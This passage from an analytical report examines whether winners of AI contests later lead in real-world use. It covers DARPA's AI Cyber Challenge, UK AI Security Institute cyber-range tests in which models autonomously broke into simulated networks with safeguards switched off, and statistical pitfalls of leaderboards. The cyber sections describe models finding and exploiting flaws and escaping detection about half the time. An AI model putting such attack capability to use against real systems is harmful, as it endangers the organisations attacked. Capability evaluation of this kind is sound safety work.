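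DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison understates what the systems cost per flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the figure as the cost of each success of any kind, counting a proof, a repair and a verdict on a report separately. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would be more than 2,300 successes, far more than the number of different flaws. The same total divided by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws is about $5,000 per flaw. Seven teams were searching the same code, so one good system working alone would presumably have cost less per flaw, but neither figure includes two years of development.

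### The engineering around the model

Every finalist used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and most also used Google's. About 70% of what the teams spent on language models went to Anthropic's. Since all the teams could use much the same models, the contest mostly compared what they had built around those models and provided little evidence about whose model was best.

Reliability decided much of the result. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, but stopped working after the third and fourth of the seven phases. Team Atlanta's system kept running and gained most of its lead after that. The team later wrote that the contest had demanded extreme engineering reliability as well as new methods.

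Smaller failures also affected the results. 42-b3yond-6ug came second for proving flaws, but a bug in the software that submitted its repairs left it with 14.2 points for them, compared with Team Atlanta's 171.0. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. Without that penalty, it would have beaten Trail of Bits and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

Zhang and colleagues tested how far simple tools would have got. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, repaired 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. The researchers conclude that a system that did only the basics, but did them reliably, would have finished in the top three. The tools had an easier job than the finalists, because they worked on one isolated problem at a time. Taesoo Kim of Team Atlanta co-wrote the study, and he had some reason to emphasise reliability,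 which was his team's greatest strength. But the records of systems going silent halfway through are hard to interpret as anything other than a reliability problem.

The language models did contribute. The finalists proved 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, often because the program accepted only carefully structured input, such as a valid PDF. Ranking the teams by their spending on language models gives the same order as the final scores, except that third and fourth place are swapped. Using models more may have helped, or systems that worked well may have had more occasions to use them. Model quality seems to have mattered less, since Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models and still came second.

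### Free code with few obvious users

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results. The agency and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that got the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Free release helped AlphaFold2 spread, but the obstacles are larger for these cybersecurity systems. Team Atlanta's system ran on a cluster of rented computers with a budget of hundreds of dollars per task. Many open-source programs depend on a few people, who need a tool that runs cheaply on one machine. They would also have to set up access to language models and decide who reviews the repairs. OSS-CRS, a project from a Georgia Tech laboratory, is trying to make the finalists' systems easier to combine and run.

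The five-year period for judging this contest lasts until 2030, so one of the finalists could still come to lead. The systems' owners could also improve them with little new work by connecting them to newer models, just as better software around the model raised Olympiad scores.

### The strongest flaw-finders of 2026

The companies that supplied the contest's models now have much more capable ones. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic's own testers found the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems when told to. Google's specialised agent, Big Sleep, found a previously unknown flaw in the widely used database program SQLite in 2024.

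Some of the evidence on OpenAI's models comes from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems for security risks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model can consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's short tests of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models were almost equal at avoiding detection, at 52% and 51% respectively. GPT-6 Astra failed to break into fully hardened targets.

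Scores on older tests exaggerate what such a model can do. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary, the model scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Descriptions of older flaws are all over the internet, so the model may have seen them in training, which could explain part of the difference. The newer flaws may also be harder. Either way, 39% is the better guide to how the model would do on a flaw that nobody has written about.

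These results make it likely that one of the large AI companies leads, but they don't show which. Irregular compared two OpenAI models with each other, and Anthropic tested its own. To find out, someone would have to run the models on the same software with the same budget and count the flaws that the software's developers confirmed. The AI Cyber Challenge met nearly all of these conditions, but it scored the teams instead of the models.

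### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether a model can break into a whole company network rather than a single program. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for these tests. Each range is a benchmark rather than a shared task, since the institute decides which models to test and when.

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which takes a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The later Mythos was also the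 first model to complete a simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as a company network whose design had been through a security review. The builders deliberately left no way in, so a model had to find one they didn't know about.

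The results came out on December 1. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the network was hard even for a strong model from earlier in the year.

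A mediocre system would be unlikely to succeed in all 12 runs by luck. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of p would succeed in all 12 with probability p^12. That probability is below 5% when p is under about 0.78, and about 1 in 4,000 when p is 0.5.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing costs. It also lists three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack:

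- The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work.
- No security team was watching the network or trying to stop the intruder.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the model more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The simulation has no security team, which is probably its most important difference from a well-run company. Irregular's tests suggest this matters, because GPT-6 Astra escaped detection only about half the time. But many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, and for them the simulation may be fairly realistic. Safeguards matter less against an attacker who can get a model that lacks them.

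*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of the change surprised the institute. In under eight months, the best result had gone from three successes in ten on a weak network to 12 in 12 on a much stronger one. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

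The December tests included only OpenAI's models, so the result is not a ranking of companies. The institute says it expects to test other laboratories' models later. Claude Mythos Preview was first on the small network but has no score on the large one.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

A model that finds many flaws makes software safer only if someone repairs them. Many crashes matter little for security. Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs for the Debian version of Linux and found 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem could turn only 250 of them, or 1.8%, into attacks that would let an intruder run commands on the computer.

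Automatic repairs save less of this work than you would expect from their numbers. Zhang and colleagues had two people check the repairs Claude Code had written for the planted flaws. Of 53 that passed every automatic test, 20 were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the flaw in place, and others changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges.

The best finalists submitted a higher share of accurate repairs, about 84% for Team Atlanta and 79% for Trail of Bits, compared with 32% for Theori and 23% for Fuzzing Brain. The less accurate teams had submitted bursts of bad repairs on one or two tasks. Accuracy could matter more to a program's maintainers than the number of flaws a system finds, because a person has to read every repair. Zhang and colleagues needed two weeks of one person's time to check 110 repairs from Claude Code and one other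 tool.

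## How often the winners went on to lead

In four of the seven fields, an organisation that had won a contest later led in real-world use. In two, the leader had entered without winning, and in one, it had not entered. These classifications are this report's own, and several were close calls. The table includes wins up to the end of 2025 because later ones are too recent to judge.

| Contest | Years | Winners | Later leader | Outcome |
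|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: dictation tests | 1992–1994 | Carnegie Mellon, LIMSI, Cambridge | Dragon, then IBM | Another entrant led |
| Translation: NIST and WMT | 2005–2025 | Google, Edinburgh, Facebook, Anthropic, Unbabel | Google | A winner led |
| Images: ImageNet | 2010–2017 | Google and seven others | Google | A winner led |
| Proteins: CASP | 2018–2024 | DeepMind, PEZYFoldings, UM-TBM, the Yang laboratory | DeepMind | A winner led |
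| Language models: SuperGLUE | 2019–2022 | Google, Microsoft, Baidu, JD | OpenAI | Another entrant led |
| Mathematics: the IMO | 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | OpenAI (provisional) | A winner led |
| Cybersecurity: DARPA's contests | 2016 and 2025 | ForAllSecure, Team Atlanta | Google's OSS-Fuzz, then probably Anthropic or OpenAI | The leader had not entered |

### Stricter and looser readings

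Two of the four successes depend on generous choices about which results and entrants to count. A stricter reader could judge image recognition by its most decisive result, the University of Toronto's in 2012, after which the winners and their method went to Google. They could also count only official entrants at the Olympiad, which would exclude OpenAI.

With a looser standard, one could count OpenAI's brief lead on GLUE in 2018 as a win. One could also accept that Cambridge's ideas reached Dragon's and IBM's dictation products, though the evidence for that is thin.

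| Reading | A winner led | Its people or method led elsewhere | Another entrant led | The leader had not entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| As coded | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Looser | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To pass an even harder test, people must have learned something from the win that they couldn't have guessed from the company's size and existing position. Only DeepMind's 2020 win clearly meets that standard.

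Two more contests are worth adding, because people often cite them as proof that winning doesn't matter or that it matters a great deal.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Orr and Kang describe the data it released as 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error:

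RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

If a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars and the customer gives 5, 3 and 3, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 4, and the RMSE is about 1.29. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

A year into the contest, a team called Korbell won a progress prize for an 8.43% improvement. According to Netflix's own account, in Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, the team had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms, and Netflix took the best two. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the lists match well. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Netflix's engineers had to make both work with more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and with new ratings arriving all the time. The company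 was still using both in 2013.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of several teams that blended hundreds of models, won the Netflix grand prize in 2009. The runner-up, The Ensemble, reached the same final score but submitted its entry 24 minutes later (Copeland, 2009, *Box office boffo for brainiacs*). At the prize-giving, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, estimated that the winning approach should make the company's recommendations twice as good.

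Netflix never put the full combination into service. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012) cites a company blog post, which said that Netflix had tested some of the new methods and found that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. Predicting star ratings had also become less important because Netflix had begun streaming films in 2007 and could see what people watched and whether they finished it. There was probably little accuracy left to gain. Amatriain notes that people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and that this limit was close to the prize threshold.

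Netflix got two algorithms from the progress prize, which the popular story that it paid a million dollars for nothing leaves out. If Netflix's own recommender counts as the leader, the contest fits the second outcome, in which the winner's people or method led elsewhere. That reading is generous to the winners, because another participant, Simon Funk, had shown in a blog post how to run matrix factorisation on so much data, and a separate group of researchers had adapted the neural network to film ratings. A stricter reader would object that Netflix, the leader, organised the contest and never entered it.

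### The DARPA driving contests

DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in March 2004, on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, the best covered 7.5 miles, and nobody won the $1 million prize (DARPA, 2014). In the second race, in 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won $2 million with a time of 6 hours 53 minutes, and two vehicles from Carnegie Mellon University finished within half an hour of it.

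Unlike the desert courses, the 2007 Urban Challenge had moving traffic. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles around a disused air base and obey traffic rules. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course. By DARPA's account, Carnegie Mellon's Boss crossed the line first and Stanford's Junior followed 19 minutes later. The judges also scored how well each vehicle followed California's driving rules, and Carnegie Mellon won.

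Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Thrun's first recruits had all taken part in the Urban Challenge. They included Chris Urmson, who had led Carnegie Mellon's winning team. The project became a separate company in 2016, according to *Waymo*, a page by X, the Google laboratory that housed it.

Google gained technology from the DARPA contests as well as people. Urmson (2015), in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, writes that Google's cars built on many of the contests' themes, such as detailed digital maps and machine learning. The Urban Challenge had also introduced a spinning sensor with 64 lasers, which could make more than a million distance measurements a second.

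Waymo now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. It probably leads the world, though the available figures aren't directly comparable. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that its cars drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone in the third quarter of 2026. Baidu's Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres across all its cities in the same quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of their California miles, so distance overstates how much useful work they did. Waymo's lead also hasn't clearly produced a profit yet. The Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion that quarter.

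Driving also fits the second outcome, but only with a longer time limit. Five years after the Urban Challenge, Google's cars were still test vehicles and there was no driverless taxi market to lead. A team's members could also do well without winning. Shift Magazine (2019) traces Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, to a co-founder who had helped build a vehicle for the 2004 race, which nobody finished, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The contests may have mattered mainly because they brought together and trained people whom companies later hired. DARPA wrote that their effect on deployment isn't easy to quantify.

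### Starting from the leaders

With these two contests added, the comparison covers nine leaders in real-world use. Four had won a contest in their field, and two, IBM and OpenAI, had entered without winning. The other three had not entered: Google in driving, Netflix in film recommendation, and whichever company now leads in finding software flaws.

A government that had watched every entrant, not just the winners, would therefore have had six of the nine on its list. It would have missed Google in driving, but could have found it by tracking where the winners went to work next. That would also have worked after ImageNet in 2012, but not in cybersecurity, where the strongest companies had only supplied the finalists' models.

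The link between winning and leading looks much weaker when the count starts from the winners. The first table covers 28 winning organisations, counting each joint team as one and each organisation once per field. Four of them led, or one in seven. Nine first won after 2021, so their five years aren't up. Without them, three of 19 led, or about one in six.

These shares are so much lower than four in seven because every field had more than one winner, and ImageNet had eight.

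### Winners and other strong entrants

Losing entrants went on to lead far less often than winners. Only two of the well over a hundred losing entrants in the seven fields, IBM and OpenAI, did so. The 2022 protein contest alone had 118 groups. But most of those entrants were academic groups, so they are a poor comparison.

Runners-up are a better one. The records name both the winner and the runner-up in four contests: ImageNet in 2014, CASP in 2020 and DARPA's two cybersecurity contests. Two of the four winners went on to lead, Google and DeepMind, and none of the runners-up did. If winning made no difference, and the two leaders were equally likely to be any of the eight organisations, both would be winners 21% of the time:

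(4/8) × (3/7) = 3/14 ≈ 0.21

That is too likely for the result to count as good evidence, and Google's strength in image search came before its win.

The driving contests show no later advantage for the winner over the runner-up. Stanford beat Carnegie Mellon in 2005 and lost to it in 2007, and Google hired from both. In the Netflix Prize, the first two teams had the same score, so the ranking did not show which had the better system.

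Comparing winners with runners-up also leaves out the strongest counterexamples, IBM and OpenAI, which lost competitions but later led. In dictation, the companies that lost had a better record of going on to lead than the universities and government laboratory that won, because only the companies were selling software.

### What happened to other winning entries

Most contests are much smaller than these, and success may only mean that the sponsor uses the result. In *Life beyond the leaderboard*, Lipstein reviews what followed contests run by DrivenData, a company he co-founded that specialises in social and scientific problems. Deployment is the largest category of outcome in the review. One winning entry now helps researchers recognise individual beluga whales from photographs. Another became the basis of a tool that identifies animals in camera-trap footage, which has more than 350 users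 and has processed over a million images and videos.

Sponsors sometimes looked beyond the winner. After a contest on detecting spacecraft, NASA put the second-placed entry onto a small satellite. Entrants had to work within the limits of the satellite's hardware, so the runner-up was already close to something NASA could use. The US weather and oceans agency, NOAA, combined the top two entries from a contest on predicting disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. The World Bank hired a data scientist who had come fifth among 2,300 participants in its contest on poverty.

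Several winning entries needed more work before people could rely on them. DrivenData's staff simplified the camera-trap model and built a web application around it for researchers who don't write code. They also turned winning methods for detecting toxic algae in satellite images into a tool for water managers.

Lipstein says that sometimes nothing happens after a contest, but doesn't say how often. A company that sells contests chose the review's examples, so they show that winning entries can reach users but can't be used to estimate a success rate. Reaching users is also easier than leading in real-world use. The beluga system, for example, could be a complete success for its sponsor even if no one else adopted it.

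### How little eight contests can settle

Even if every contest were coded correctly, the sample would be too small to give a useful rate. Mathematics is the most doubtful case because its five-year period runs until 2030. If we leave it out and add the Netflix and driving contests, the winner went on to lead in three of eight contests. Cybersecurity stays in because five years have passed since its first contest.

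The Wilson interval is a standard way to find which underlying rates are compatible with a small sample. For an observed share p in n cases, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 3/8 and n = 8, this becomes

(0.375 + 0.240 ± 0.413) / 1.480

or about 14% to 69%. The true rate could be one in seven or more than two in three. If the Netflix and driving contests also count as successes, because the winners' people or methods led elsewhere, the result is five in eight and the range is 31% to 86%. Narrowing the range to about 10 points either side of 37.5% would take around 90 contests.

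The original seven cases are no more informative. Four successes in seven gives a range of 25% to 84%, and the stricter reading, which counts only two successes, gives 8% to 64%.

The formula also assumes that the contests are independent, which they aren't. All three successes among the eight belong to Google or its DeepMind laboratory, and Google was also behind Waymo and OSS-Fuzz. Someone who ignored the contests and named Google every time would have been right in five of the eight fields, compared with three for the winners. That strategy benefits from hindsight, since Google didn't exist when Cambridge won in 1994, but it shows that Google's size might explain much of the pattern.

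### The contests people remember

Marot, Rousseau and Xu write in *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) that thousands of machine learning contests take place each year and many are soon forgotten. Kaggle alone had hosted more than 600 by the end of 2023. The contests people still discuss are unlikely to be typical, because a winner's later success helps make a contest famous.

Studying only the contests people remember can greatly overstate how often winners went on to lead. Suppose the winner went on to lead in ten of 100 contests, and people remember eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Anyone who studied the 17 remembered contests would find that winners led in 47% of them, when the true rate across all 100 is 10%.

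Something like this has probably affected the seven fields here. CASP had held 12 rounds before DeepMind first entered, and none of them appears in the table. Few people outside biology would have heard of CASP without AlphaFold. If each round counted as a separate contest, the 2020 success would be one result among many.

A list of famous contests can also over-represent failures. The Netflix Prize is well known partly because the company didn't use the winning entry, which makes a better story than a sponsor quietly adopting one. The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody can measure either from such a list. A fairer count would start with every contest that one platform held in a given year and follow the winners and runners-up for five years.

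## Why competition results and field capability diverge

Seven fields are too few to show why contest winners so often don't lead in real-world use. Medical imaging offers better evidence because its researchers have run hundreds of contests and reanalysed many of them together. A weaker system can win through luck or because the test is a poor match for real-world use. Even when the best system wins, its makers may lack the data, money or customers to lead.

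### Luck at the top

The winner's curse is the tendency of a top score to overstate true ability, because the top place goes partly to luck. Suppose that 20 entrants all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the contest scores each of them on 2,000 independent items. The formula applied earlier to Baidu's ImageNet submissions gives each score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.89 percentage points. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which studies ways of combining judgments, shows that the highest of N equally good estimates is too high by an average of

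σ × m_N

where σ is the standard error and m_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 entrants m_N is about 1.87, so the expected winning score is about 81.7%. The runner-up would average about 81.3%. The leaderboard would typically show a lead of 0.4 points when the entrants don't differ in ability at all.

The same arithmetic favours erratic entrants over steady ones. *Decision System Engineering* describes ten bidders competing for an item worth the same to all of them. One bidder knows its exact value and wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. A system that always performed at its true level would win just as rarely against nine equally good but less predictable rivals, even though many users would prefer the steady system.

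Real contests usually give everyone the same items, which reduces the problem. An unusually easy test raises all the scores together, and luck that everyone shares can't decide who wins. If the errors in any two entrants' scores have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected advantage shrinks to

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_N

With ρ = 0.75, the expected winning score falls to about 80.8% and the average lead over the runner-up to about 0.2 points. The luck that all 20 entrants share still has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points in this example, so all their scores could easily be a point too high. Testing entrants on the same items makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't make any one score a better estimate of true accuracy.

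Entrants usually differ in ability, so part of a winner's lead is real. The formula for translation metrics also applies here. If the entrants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors are independent, a winner who scores 4 points above average would have a true accuracy about 3.3 points above average.

Scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high even when the test is kept secret, because the error comes from the limited number of tasks rather than from cheating. *SOTA or Luck?* makes this point about private benchmarks and adds that scores near the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason. It proposes resampling the tasks many times, ranking the models again each time, and grouping them into tiers.

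The effect is large in real contests. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) examined eight medical contests on Kaggle, which splits its hidden test data into a public part for the live leaderboard and a private part for the final ranking. They measured the noise in the scoring by the spread of the differences between public and private scores, then compared it with the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10%.

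In five of the eight contests, the noise in the scores was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top tenth. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, scores fell from the public part of the test data to the private part by more than the winner's lead. Only in the other two was the winner clearly better than that entry.

### Small choices that change the winner

Competitions can have very few test cases. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 contests with 549 tasks and found a median of 20 test cases per task. Small test sets are understandable because scanning patients and hiring experts is expensive, but 20 cases are too few to tell which of two closely matched entries is better.

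To test how stable the rankings were, the researchers took 56 tasks from 2015 in which software had to outline an organ or a tumour. They re-ranked the entrants 1,000 times, using test sets drawn at random from each task's own cases, with repeats allowed. First place was stable in only 21% of tasks under the most common metric, and in 11% and 9% under two others. In one task, 67% of the losing teams could have come first if a single case had been removed, though the case was not the same for every team.

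The choice of metric also affected the rankings. The Hausdorff distance measures the largest gap between the software's outline and the expert's. A common variant ignores the largest 5% of gaps, so that one stray pixel can't ruin a score. Both versions are reasonable, but in one task, switching from the standard version to the variant moved an entrant from last of ten to first.

Experts also disagree about where a tumour ends. A few of the 2015 tasks had outlines from several experts, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. Swapping one expert's outlines for another's changed the ranking in 15% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the metric.

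Several contests ignored missing results when they averaged scores, so entrants could have ranked higher by hiding their failures. An entrant that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three patients averages 0.7 and loses to a rival that scores 0.8 on all three. If it leaves out the third patient, its average rises to 0.9 and it wins. A hospital can't leave out its difficult patients, so it would want the rival ranked first. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing entries in the 2015 tasks could have come first if their entrants had submitted only the most plausible results.

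### When the two scores only partly agree

Even with unlimited test items, a contest would still predict field capability only as well as the two are correlated. Suppose that entrants' contest scores and field scores are jointly normal with correlation r. For two entrants picked at random, the chance that the one with the better contest score is also better in the field is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, take the difference between the two entrants' contest scores and the difference between their field scores. After rescaling, the two differences behave like the shadows that a randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the cosine of the angle between the lines is r. The shadows point in opposite directions with probability arccos(r)/π, and the formula gives the remaining probability.

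| Correlation between contest and field | Chance that the better contestant is better in the field |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.7 between competition scores and field capability would be impressive for most tests, but the competition would still rank two entrants in the wrong order a quarter of the time. With 20 entrants, the winner would perform well above average in the field, but two or three of the others would typically perform better.

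Contest scores are less helpful to a buyer who has already narrowed the choice to a few leading systems. If scores on the shortlist vary only 30% as much as those of the whole field, a correlation of 0.7 between contest scores and real-world performance falls to about 0.28 within the shortlist, and the buyer has about a 59% chance of choosing the better of two systems. This may partly explain why further gains on ImageNet often made little difference in practical tasks among models that were already accurate on it.

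### Patients who aren't like the test

One reason for a low correlation is distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data met in use. *A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* (Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect of this shift on software that detects bleeding in the brain. The researchers trained the software on 21,784 scans from a 2019 contest dataset, then tested it on the dataset's own test scans and on all 5,965 eligible head scans from one year of emergency patients at a Toronto hospital.

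| Measure | Contest dataset | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bleeds that the software detected | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Share of scans without bleeding that it cleared | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 96.5% | 66.3% |
| Share of scans that showed bleeding | 35.2% | 11.3% |

The software missed about one bleed in 80 on the contest data and one in 11 at the hospital. The share of correct alarms fell more sharply, mostly because bleeds were rarer at the hospital. When the researchers resampled the hospital's scans to match the contest's proportion of bleeds, 89.3% of the alarms were correct. A contest can easily create this gap by including many positive cases, which makes sense for comparing systems on a limited number of scans.

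Based on the contest data, one would have expected about eight missed bleeds, but there were 59. Salehinejad and colleagues still present their results as good news, with some justification. There was less than one false alarm a day, and a panel of specialists found 17 of the 59 missed scans hard to judge even with the patients' other scans available.

*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* cites a review of 86 medical algorithms in which performance fell on outside data in 81% of cases. Some systems had probably learned cues that exist only in their training data. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung sometimes include a chest drain, which is the treatment for it. Software can score well by detecting the drain, but this won't help it diagnose new patients, who don't have one yet.

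However, a general fall in accuracy needn't change which system is best, as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed. Rankings change only when some systems lose more accuracy than others, as may have happened in a 2022 contest on diagnosing heart problems from recordings. *A recurrent neural network and parallel hidden Markov model algorithm*, which describes one of the entries, reports that the ranking changed significantly between the practice set and the final test. Teams could submit up to ten times to the practice set, where 38% of patients had abnormal outcomes, compared with 51% in the final test. The practice set was also small, so chance probably contributed.

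### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test material in a system's training data. Suppose that a model has seen 20% of a test's questions and remembers all the answers, but would get only 70% of new questions right. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

which beats an uncontaminated rival that gets 74%. Unlike the noise in a small test, this error doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows.

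A model can score well on a benchmark partly because it saw the questions in training, even if nobody intended to cheat. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models trained on much of the internet may already have seen. One example it discusses is GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some of their success came from having seen the originals.

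Bean and colleagues also warn that a field's methods can gradually come to suit a popular benchmark, even if no model has seen the answers. This worry led Recht and colleagues to rebuild ImageNet's test set.

### What the score leaves out

Contests rank entrants by something the organisers can calculate, which may not be what users care about most. Suppose that one system is 95% accurate and costs 50 cents per case, and another is 94% accurate and costs 5 cents. If each mistake costs the user $20 to put right, the average total per case is

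- first system: 0.05 × $20 + $0.50 = $1.50
- second system: 0.06 × $20 + $0.05 = $1.25

The less accurate system is better unless a mistake costs more than $45. An accuracy contest would rank the more accurate system higher regardless of what a mistake costs the user. It would do so even if that system took an hour to answer or crashed once a day, unless the rules penalised delays and failures.

Some organisers try to count such costs. The 2022 heart contest scored part of the task with a formula meant to represent the practical concerns of low-cost screening. But other studies use standard measures, so researchers can't easily compare their results with the contest's.

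Even measures of accuracy can hide the failures that matter. The Dice score, the usual measure for outlining tasks, is

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of software's region + size of expert's region)

A stroke patient's scan might show one large area of damage covering 10,000 points and ten small ones of 20 points each. Software that outlines the large area perfectly but misses all the small ones gets a Dice score of 0.99, although it finds only one of the 11 areas. A doctor looking for the cause of the stroke might need the small areas, since their pattern can be a clue.

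The organisers of a 2022 stroke contest scored entries on several measures. *DeepISLES* (de la Rosa, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overall winner was best at finding separate areas of damage, while the runner-up was best at measuring their extent. The better system therefore depended on what the doctor wanted to know.

Using several measures can lead to counting the same one twice. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* reports that this happened in three of 138 medical imaging contests, whose organizers unknowingly combined two versions of the same measure.

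Entrants work towards whatever the organisers measure. *Why Is the Winner the Best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) studied all 80 contests at two medical imaging conferences in 2021. Highly ranked teams stood out for designing their methods around the contest's metrics and for analysing the cases where their systems failed. Analysing failures should also help in a hospital, but designing around a metric helps there only if the metric is a good one. WMT's preliminary ranking in 2025 shows how far a metric can favour systems built around it.

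### Tests that don't measure what they name

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people think it measures. This matters most for broad abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review how the developers of 445 benchmarks handled construct validity. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To compare models, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

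When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also covered only papers from leading conferences, which leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. But the reviewers would have to be badly wrong for most benchmarks to resemble real work.

Exams written for people can mislead in less obvious ways when used to test AI models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A test can also measure more than its makers intended. About a fifth of the benchmarks the team reviewed required answers in a particular format, and a model that reasoned correctly could lose points for getting the format wrong.

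Researchers can look for these problems by comparing tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the idea, which comes from psychology. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The scores should also agree with each other more than they agree with scores for something else, such as writing style. In the simplest version, a model's score on test j is

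score_j = a_j × ability + e_j

where a_j is how strongly the test depends on the shared ability and e_j is everything particular to that test, including luck. With several tests, a researcher can estimate the two parts separately. A contest with a single test can't separate them, and its winner may simply have the largest e.

### Who enters, and what they have to sell

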